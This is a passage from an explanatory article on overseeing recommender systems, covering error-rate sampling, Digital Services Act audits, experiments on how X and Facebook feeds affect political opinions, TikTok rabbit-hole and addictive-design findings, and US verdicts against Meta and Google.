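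| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 521 |

These figures assume that inspectors never miss an error. If they catch only 31%, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with the harder errors, and find none in 30,000 items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,100, or 32,000 errors a day. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors. At that catch rate, the limit would be about 23,000 errors a day. An operator can estimate its own inspectors' catch rate by planting known errors in the sample.

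Rare groups need separate samples. If one recommendation in 1,000 goes to a customer with a severe allergy, a random sample of 30,000 includes about 30 such recommendations. Even if all 30 are safe, the error rate among these customers could still be nearly 10%. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends on which outputs reviewers see as well as on how competent they are. The shop should inspect far more of its suggestions to customers with allergies and show inspectors the allergy on the screen.

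### Rollback, and two faults in live feeds

Rollback means replacing a faulty version with the last one that worked. Once somebody has noticed a fault, engineers can often stop it this way within minutes, without understanding the cause. They also need to remove the user reactions that the faulty version collected, or the next round of training will use them. Rollback doesn't detect faults, and the time before anybody notices one, which counts towards Christiano's latency, can be much longer than the repair.

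In February 2025, Instagram's Reels video feed began showing people violent and gory clips. Users complained publicly on 26 February, and Meta said the next day that it had fixed the error, CNBC reported. Users detected the fault because it was obvious without a comparison group.

The Verge reported in 2022, from an internal document, that Facebook's News Feed had failed to demote posts by accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. Views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. Engineers noticed the surge in October 2021 but could not find the cause. The surge died down and returned several times, ending only when they fixed the ranking about five months later, on 11 March 2022. Meta said that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics.

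The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until 2021, so rolling back to the previous week's version would not have removed it. Engineers could see the problem through monitoring, but a reader who saw one of the posts could not tell that the software should have ranked it lower.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

All these safeguards depend on the operator's willingness to look for faults and act on them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds outside pressure for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 28 of them by August 2026, when the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reported in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. Three articles matter most here:

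- Article 34 requires the company to assess its service's systemic risks every year, including risks to children, health, elections and fundamental rights. It must consider how its recommenders influence those risks. It must also make an assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.
- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.
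- Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company hires the auditor and must give it access to the relevant data. The report becomes public, and an auditor that finds a failing must recommend a remedy.

The duty to assess a feature before launch is similar to testing before release. TikTok's Lite Rewards programme gave users points for activities such as watching videos, and TikTok withdrew it from the EU. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, cites the withdrawal as an example of what can happen when a platform skips that assessment.

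The Commission's case against the online marketplace Temu shows what it expects under Article 35. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. In November it preliminarily found that the company's safeguards were inadequate too, which Temu may contest. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them in physical checks. It also often failed to act on spot-check results and had not increased inspections or human moderators in line with its listings. The criticism about growth makes statistical sense because a clean sample of 30,000 supports the same error rate in a marketplace of any size, and at that rate doubling the listings doubles the number of dangerous products.

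The Commission has applied the same law to feeds. After a preliminary finding against TikTok, it suggested changes that included regular testing of the recommender, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*.

### What the published audits say about recommenders

Annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company has working safeguards than to catching errors, because they are slow. The first audits of the large social media platforms covered August 2023 to June 2024 and appeared in late 2024, so the public might not have learned of a fault from August 2023 for about fifteen months. A feed making 100 million recommendations a day would have made about 45 billion in that time.

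So far they have only partly done even that. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditor, EY, compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings and concluded that the settings affected them, but did not report by how much. In two nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could find and change the settings. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted that it could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders during the year. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive conclusions on evidence that was no stronger.

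In its report on YouTube, EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for other platforms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calls this a white flag. EY did check that the main factors in YouTube's code matched the public description. That check is useful, but a recommender can match its description and still harm people.

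X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical and found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender influenced systemic risks. X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. It had counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to also consider the risk of leaving the posts up. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation among other reasons, and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the next year. Albert reports that BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

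Many auditors follow this practice, reasoning that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for it. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how the practice continued in the 2026 reports, where Deloitte declined to judge how the fashion marketplace Shein explains its recommenders and lets users change them. As a result, auditors often give no opinion on the subjects that worry regulators most. FTI was blunter in the same round, concluding that the marketplace AliExpress had not demonstrated that its measures against illegal and unsafe products worked well enough.

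The overall grades are hard to interpret. In the second round of audits, 19 platforms received negative overall opinions and only one received a fully positive one, according to Compact (2026), an article by staff at KPMG, which is one of the auditors. Yet the share of individual obligations with a negative opinion fell from 11% to 6%, and the share with a positive opinion rose from 72% to 79%. Neither trend shows whether recommenders became safer.

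Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors test a recommender's behaviour directly by creating accounts that imitate different users, having them watch and click, and recording what they are shown. Such a test could reveal, for instance, whether a simulated teenager sees more and more videos about dieting. The results go out of date quickly because platforms often change their systems, which is a reason to repeat the test throughout the year.

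Simulated accounts cannot show how a recommender affects real people, so outsiders need the operator's own comparisons. The civil society groups Liberties and EPD found that the platforms' risk assessments list many safeguards but contain no baseline measurements or analysis of what would have happened without those safeguards. A long-running comparison group can provide both, and an operator that has one could publish the results without revealing its code or any user's history.

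## Can the effects of a recommender be undone?

When a grocery shop rolls back a faulty recommender, it gets its old software back within minutes. Its customers have still seen the bad suggestions, and some of them have bought and eaten the food. Undoing a recommendation can mean reversing any of five things:

- The item on the screen. The viewer swipes, and another clip takes its place.
- The system's profile of the user, meaning the record of past behaviour and whatever the model calculates from it. The operator can delete it at once, while the user usually has to change it by behaving differently.
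- The user's habits and followed accounts. Unfollowing an account takes one tap, but the user has to want to do it.
- The user's beliefs. Neither the operator nor the user can simply reset them.
- Outcomes in the world, such as a purchase, a vote or the closure of a small firm.

How long these effects last matters because lasting damage counts towards $\rho$, the most that one decision can cost in Christiano's bound.

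### The item and the profile

A recommended item is easy to replace, though a viewer can't unsee one that gives away a football score. The profile a recommender builds of a user takes longer to change. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this on YouTube with automated accounts that first copied the viewing of real users and then switched to moderate videos. The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* reports that the suggestions beside the video became moderate after about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly. Watching 30 videos takes five hours if each lasts ten minutes, but 15 minutes if each lasts 30 seconds.

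An automated account changes its viewing completely, but a person trying to avoid gambling videos may still click on one in ten of them, and each click adds to the profile they are trying to change. Profiles can also revert after they have changed, as the section on feedback buttons describes for TikTok.

### How a recommender narrows its own data

A user can correct a profile only by reacting to items that differ from the recommender's usual suggestions, and the recommender controls how often those items appear. An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong.

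Suppose a viewer finishes 40% of cooking clips and 60% of astronomy clips. The video feed starts with no information, so it shows five clips of each kind. The viewer finishes two of the cooking clips and, by bad luck, only one of the astronomy clips. (The chance of finishing one or none is about 9%.) From then on, the feed shows whichever topic has the higher completion rate so far:

| | Cooking clips finished | Estimate | Astronomy clips finished | Estimate |
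|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 clips | 2 of 5 | 40% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| After 110 clips | 42 of 105 | 40% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| After 1,010 clips | 402 of 1,005 | 40% | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The estimate for cooking is correct and becomes more certain with every clip. The estimate for astronomy stays at a third of the true figure because the feed no longer shows any astronomy. The viewer finishes 40 clips in every 100 but could be finishing 60. Engineers who compare the model's predictions with what the viewer does will find the predictions accurate, because they can only check the clips the feed showed.

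To correct this, the feed has to show some clips that are not predicted to do well, which engineers call exploration. More data and faster retraining do not help. If five clips in every 100 are about astronomy, then after 200 more clips the viewer has seen ten of them and finished about six. The estimate rises to 7 of 15, or 47%, and the feed switches to astronomy. A viewer who dislikes astronomy sees a few unwanted clips.

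The loop can also change the viewer. Someone who sees only cooking clips for a year may come to like them more, and the model then accurately records a taste that the feed helped create. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on this circular training, which can make users behave more alike. An operator that rolls back a faulty version can delete the reactions that version collected, but it cannot recover the reactions viewers would have had to clips they never saw.

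### The experiment on X

Following accounts creates a similar loop on X, because the software includes recent posts by those accounts among the candidates for a user's feed. If the feed leads someone to follow a new account, that choice affects what they see later, even if they turn the algorithm off.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested how this affects people's politics. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts by followed accounts with the newest first. The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States, of whom 76% were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers, working without X's involvement, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before,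 and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks.

The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Of those who started on the chronological feed, 626 stayed and 580 switched to the algorithmic feed. Of those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,918 stayed and 1,841 switched to the chronological feed.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Difference, in points (95% confidence interval) | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off | Difference, in points |
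|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
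| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | 9.8% | 10.0% | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | 12.5% | 11.8% | −0.7 |

The confidence intervals give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Small mismatches in the table come from rounding. Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative on all three political questions. Switching it off had no statistically significant effect in any row. The three groups that had recently used the algorithm resemble one another, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed differs from them.

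Switching the recommender on moved a combined index of all the questions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the movement, and Democrats hardly changed, though the sample was too small to be sure.

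Party loyalty did not change in either direction, and neither did affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. The feed apparently did change what people thought about issues in the news.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts each feed would show them. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% of those in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, against 21.5% in the chronological feed) and entertainment accounts (51.6% against 42.4%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and a slightly larger share of liberal ones (33.0% against 32.0%). The algorithmic feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than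 twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but it increased the conservative share more.

Gauthier and colleagues think followed accounts explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. People who switched it on followed more conservative activists, but people who switched it off did not unfollow the accounts they already had. The researchers also found that, at the end of the experiment, the chronological feed would have shown 60% more posts by conservative accounts to people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than to people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off then would therefore not have restored the feed the first group had in July.

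This is good evidence that a recommender can change what people see after they stop using it, but weaker evidence about what changed their opinions. Only about four more people in every 100 followed any conservative account, while between five and seven more gave the conservative answer to each political question. People who already followed such accounts may have added others, but some of the change in opinion probably came directly from the posts in the feed.

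### Whether the change of opinion lasts

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that exposure to X's algorithm has persistent effects on political attitudes. Their evidence is that people who started using the algorithm changed their opinions, while a different group who stopped using it did not change back. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so they inferred the persistence rather than observing it directly.

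The two sets of users had chosen different feeds before the experiment began. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers reweighted the data to match the two sets on such characteristics, and the results held, but they acknowledge that they could not do this for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who bother to choose their own feed might pay closer attention to it and so react more strongly when it changes. In that case, the algorithm's regular users might have kept their opinions simply because they are less sensitive to any feed.

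The group that started on the chronological feed was also much smaller (1,206 people, compared with 3,759), so the estimated effects of switching on are imprecise, and several of the intervals come close to zero. If the true effect of switching on were a gain of only one percentage point on the question about the Trump investigations, it would exactly match the one-point loss from switching off.

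The combined index is more convincing. It moved by 0.12 standard deviations when people switched the recommender on and by 0.02 in the same direction when others switched it off. The published P value for the second result implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, so an immediate and complete reversal, which would be −0.12, is very unlikely. The two groups responded differently, but it is unclear whether this is because the effects persist or because the people differ.

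Many people in the chronological group had presumably used the algorithmic feed before turning it off, since it was the default. If its effects never faded, they should have carried those effects into the experiment, and switching the feed back on should have changed them less than it did. Either the earlier effects had worn off or the 2023 algorithm promoted different posts from the version they had used before.

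Seven weeks may also be too short to undo years of exposure. Nobody knows whether the effect persists, grows or fades in the long run, as the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions from Science Media Centre Spain.

A better test would start with users of the chronological feed and run for fourteen weeks. One group would keep that feed, a second would switch to the algorithm for the whole period, and a third would use the algorithm for seven weeks and then switch back. If the third group ended up close to the first, the change would be reversible. Each group would need about 900 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.5 percentage points, or about 3,700 for the same chance of detecting half that difference. X could easily recruit that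 many people, though outside researchers would find it hard.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Before the X experiment, the best evidence came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

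The new feed led people to spend much less time on both platforms and showed them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook it also showed them fewer uncivil posts. But it did not significantly change their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarization.

UT Austin's *first findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes two companion experiments of the same length. One removed reshared posts, and the other showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the second experiment cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes. Meta influenced the research questions and design. The independent academic who observed the project criticised this influence but still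 considered the studies rigorous.

All three experiments changed the feeds of people who had already been using the algorithm, often for years, so they resembled the half of the X experiment that switched it off. They are evidence that switching off an algorithm does not quickly change opinions. Many people took this to mean that feed algorithms have little effect on politics, but it could also mean that the effects remain after the algorithm is switched off.

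Iyer lists the researchers' other explanations. Three months may have been too short, and participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Persuasion is also difficult, and information often has only small, temporary effects on opinion. That last explanation gives some hope that opinions recover by themselves.

Leaving a platform may have more effect than changing its feed. In another part of the project, researchers randomly selected some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivation reduced net votes for Trump, although the result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance. They also report that a 2018 Facebook deactivation experiment reduced polarization. These results fit their explanation, since people who deactivate their accounts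 also stop seeing posts from everyone they follow.

### Slanted videos and hostile posts

Liu and colleagues tested a much shorter exposure. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of them, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly split. The average session lasted 23 minutes. The researchers surveyed people about a week before their session and immediately after it.

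The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher, and conservatives chose a share 12 points lower. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the largest effect was 0.03 for conservatives and 0.05 for moderates, both in one experiment on the minimum wage, and most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The fourth experiment assigned some people a series of increasingly extreme videos, with no choice of what to watch, and also found no substantial effects. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

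Changing people's exposure to specific posts in a real feed has had clearer results. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds, and a language model identified posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others over the next seven days.

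People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Those who saw fewer also reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when asked while scrolling. The researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment, so this effect was probably brief. They measured warmth only once after the experiment, on the following day, so they do not know how long the change lasted.

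In a longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test alternative feed rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. The control group kept the normal ranking, and the others had one of five alternatives, such as promoting posts that might appeal to both parties or adding news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They did not affect well-being or news knowledge, and time spent on X rose slightly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feed on their phones.

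### Do the experiments conflict?

| | Change | People | Length | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 on X | 7 weeks | More conservative on issues; no change in affective polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 on X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | Over 20,000 each on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
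| Liu and colleagues | More slanted or more extreme videos | 8,883 on an imitation of YouTube | 23 minutes on average | Little or none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1,256 on X | 10 days, 7 with changed feeds | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 on three platforms | 6 months | Gap between parties about 1.5 degrees narrower |

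The results conflict less than they seem to. Both experiments that switched an algorithm off found no change in opinions. The X experiment and the video experiments differ on whether a slanted selection can shift someone's views, but the lengths of exposure were very different. Half of Piccardi and colleagues' participants spent more than 19 minutes a day on X. At 19 minutes a day, seven weeks come to almost 16 hours, about 40 times the average video session. The questions also differed. Most people already have an opinion on gun control, and fewer had a settled view of a criminal investigation in that week's news.

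The results on affective polarization look harder to reconcile, because polarization changed when researchers reordered posts but not when people changed feeds. A likely reason is that the reordering was much more precise. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and left most of the feed unchanged. Replacing the whole algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources.

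This suggests that switching to a chronological feed may not be enough to repair the damage. Showing fewer of the posts that caused the harm, or more of something better, seems more promising. But neither experiment on reordering followed people after they got their old feed back, so there is no evidence that the improvement would last once the better ranking ended.

Short experiments can also underestimate effects that build up slowly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on lessons from industry, cites an experiment in which the music service Pandora changed how many adverts listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. More varied recommendations on YouTube's home page increased the number of people who watched every day, and the increase was still growing during a test of more than four months. These experiments measured habits,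 and beliefs may behave differently, but the results are still a reason not to treat seven weeks without a visible effect as proof that a recommender is harmless.

### Outcomes in the world

A temporary change in someone's beliefs can have a permanent result if they act on those beliefs before the change wears off. Suppose a feed makes a voter slightly more hostile to a candidate in October, and the hostility is gone by December. If it changed their vote in November, they can't take that vote back. The harm depends on when the effect occurs as well as how long it lasts, so an operator has less room for error in the weeks before an election than in the weeks after it.

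The same is true of money and health. If the grocery shop mistakenly ranks the biscuit maker's product too low, sales may recover the day after the shop corrects the ranking, but the maker does not get back the income it lost. If the mistake lasts three months and the maker has savings for only two, the maker runs out of money before the correction. A customer who stops drinking the lemonade that the shop kept recommending may still need a filling for a tooth it damaged. Some people also find the habit hard to give up, and compulsive use is one of the harms that build up from many small recommendations.

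Operators can reverse some of these outcomes if they prepare. The shop could refund customers and, if it kept a record of past rankings, compensate the biscuit maker for lost sales. Without that record, neither the shop nor the biscuit maker could work out what the mistake had cost.

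## When do many small errors add up to serious harm?

Recommendations that are individually trivial can together do serious harm in three ways. One person may receive the same kind of item hundreds of times. The harm may fall almost entirely on a few vulnerable people. One system may slightly influence millions of people in the same direction. An operator who judges each suggestion separately will miss all three patterns, and so would an employee who checked each one before it appeared.

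### Repetition to one person

Repetition is most dangerous when each item does more harm than the one before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing $n$ sad clips in one day harms a viewer by $0.01 \times n^2$ cents. If 500 people see one clip each, the total harm is 5 cents. If one person sees all 500, it is $25.

The 500th clip alone adds about ten cents, roughly a thousand times as much as the first. An operator who estimated $\rho$, the most harm one decision can do, from somebody's first sad clip would underestimate it by a factor of about a thousand. The true relationship between the number of clips and the harm is unknown, and some effects may weaken as people get used to them. But the example shows why an operator cannot work out the harm of a long sequence by testing single items.

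### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a new version of the video feed makes 99% of users better off by 1 unit and 1% worse off by 50. The average change is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 50 = +0.49$$

A new version of a recommendation system can improve the average result and leave the median user better off, yet make 10,000 out of a million users much worse off. It will still pass a staged release that measures only the average, because that measure doesn't reveal the harm to those users.

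The operator cannot simply look for the people who got worse, because nobody uses the old and new versions at the same time, and a bad week can have many causes. It can compare averages within a group that it chose beforehand. If the group makes up a share $g$ of all users and includes everyone the new version harms, the average change in the group is

$$\frac{(g - 0.01) \times 1 - 0.01 \times 50}{g} = 1 - \frac{0.51}{g}$$

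| Share of users in the group | Average change |
|---|---|
| 100% | +0.49 |
| 50% | −0.02 |
| 10% | −4.1 |
| 1% | −50 |

An operator can detect the problem with even a rough guess about who is vulnerable, because the average effect is negative in any group that includes everyone harmed and makes up less than 51% of users. A video service could look separately at under-18s, people who use the app after midnight, or people who watch a lot of videos about dieting. But the most useful groups are often defined by health, which is sensitive information that an operator may not have and that users may not want it to guess.

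### The same push for millions of people

A recommender can make the same error everywhere. Shop assistants make bad suggestions too, but their prejudices differ, so many of their errors cancel out. About 170 million people in the European Union use TikTok, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). If each of them received one small push in a random direction, the net effect would typically be about 13,000 pushes one way or the other. If a fault in the ranking pushed them all the same way, the net effect would be 170 million pushes.

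Small pushes also move some people across a threshold. Suppose that distress follows a bell curve and that 2% of people are distressed enough to need treatment. A push of 0.05 standard deviations, which most people would never notice, would raise that share to about 2.25%. Among 170 million people, about 430,000 more would need treatment.

### How a feed becomes a rabbit hole

The loop that hides astronomy clips from somebody who would have enjoyed them can also fill a feed with distressing ones. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed does this, in breach of the Digital Services Act. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains the mechanism that the Commission describes, using the example of videos about weight loss:

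1. A user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss or body image.
2. The recommender treats this as a sign of interest. It cannot tell whether the user enjoyed the videos or found them upsetting and hard to look away from.
3. It recommends more videos of the same type.
4. The user now has more of them to watch, so the next round of viewing contains even stronger signs of interest.

A simple model shows how fast this can go. Suppose 5% of a feed consists of sad clips, and after each session the recommender adjusts the share of every theme in proportion to how long the user watched it. If the user spends $r$ times as long on a sad clip as on any other, the ratio of sad clips to the rest grows by a factor of $r$ each session:

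| Sessions | Sad clips, if watched 10% longer | Sad clips, if watched 50% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 8% | 29% |
| 10 | 12% | 75% |
| 20 | 26% | 99% |

The user never asks for sad clips and never presses "like". Real recommenders use many other signals and deliberately add variety, so their feeds would shift more slowly and probably stop well short of 99% sad clips. But a rule against showing two sad clips in a row, for example, would still allow sad clips to fill half the feed.

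The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to content about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials said they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the "what I eat in a day" trend. A human reviewer would have no reason to stop such a video, and removing the worst content would not address this problem.

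According to the Commission, TikTok identified some of these risks in its own assessments but failed to analyse them properly or take effective measures. Its attempts to add variety do not reduce the repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "Not interested" button loses its effect after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

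Dropping viewing time would remove the signal that people give without meaning to, but it would not end the loop completely, because an unhappy teenager may also like and share sad videos. TikTok would also lose its most plentiful data about users who never press anything, so their feeds might become less relevant. The Commission evidently thinks the change is worth making anyway.

Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot adapt to them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the results. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach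 of DSA*.

The case is still preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. The Commission may then make a final decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

### The findings on addictive design

Addictive design differs from a rabbit hole because it concerns how hard people find it to stop watching, rather than what they watch. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), some of these features put users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos.

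The Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These measurements can detect a problem that doesn't show up in total viewing time, which counts an hour at three in the morning before school the same as an hour on a Saturday afternoon.

The Commission was not persuaded by TikTok's existing tools, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo and said it would challenge them by every available means.

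In July the Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design against Meta as well, and separate findings against TikTok on the protection of minors. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) describes the TikTok findings on minors as part of a growing scrutiny of how platforms work. All of these cases are at the same preliminary stage as the rabbit-hole case.

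The February demands treat the recommender as one part of a larger system, which is probably realistic. Autoplay starts another recommended video every few seconds, which can keep the viewer watching, and notifications bring back people who had left. Both features would be less effective with a weaker recommender. Because they work together, evidence that people use TikTok compulsively does not show how much of the compulsion comes from the ranking.

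### What American juries decided

American plaintiffs face an extra obstacle because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In a Los Angeles case, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. therefore challenged the design of Instagram and YouTube. They argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps resemble a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). K.G.M. said that she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health.

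The jury found for K.G.M. on 25 March 2026. On Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors found that Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram, that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. They gave the same answers about YouTube on a separate form and also found that YouTube had failed to give an adequate warning. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) reports damages of $6 million, with Meta liable for $4.2 million and Google for $1.8 million.

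The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state alleged that Meta hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effects on children's mental health. CBS News reported that jurors found false or misleading statements and "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. They counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each (Agraz, 2026, *Meta Ordered to Pay $375 Million in New Mexico Child Safety Case*). Meta said it would appeal.

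In August, in the second part of the New Mexico case, a judge ruled without a jury that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers public health or safety. The judge compared the platforms' effects on families, schools and hospitals to factory pollution. Meta has to pay $567 million and, for five years, limit teenagers' monthly use and restrict notifications, among other measures. It plans to appeal (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

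The same judge declined to order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, repeatedly citing Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech, as KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports. European regulators are demanding changes to a ranking system that an American judge felt unable to alter. If other courts agree with this judge, American cases may limit how long children use a feed but leave the operator free to choose what the feed rewards.

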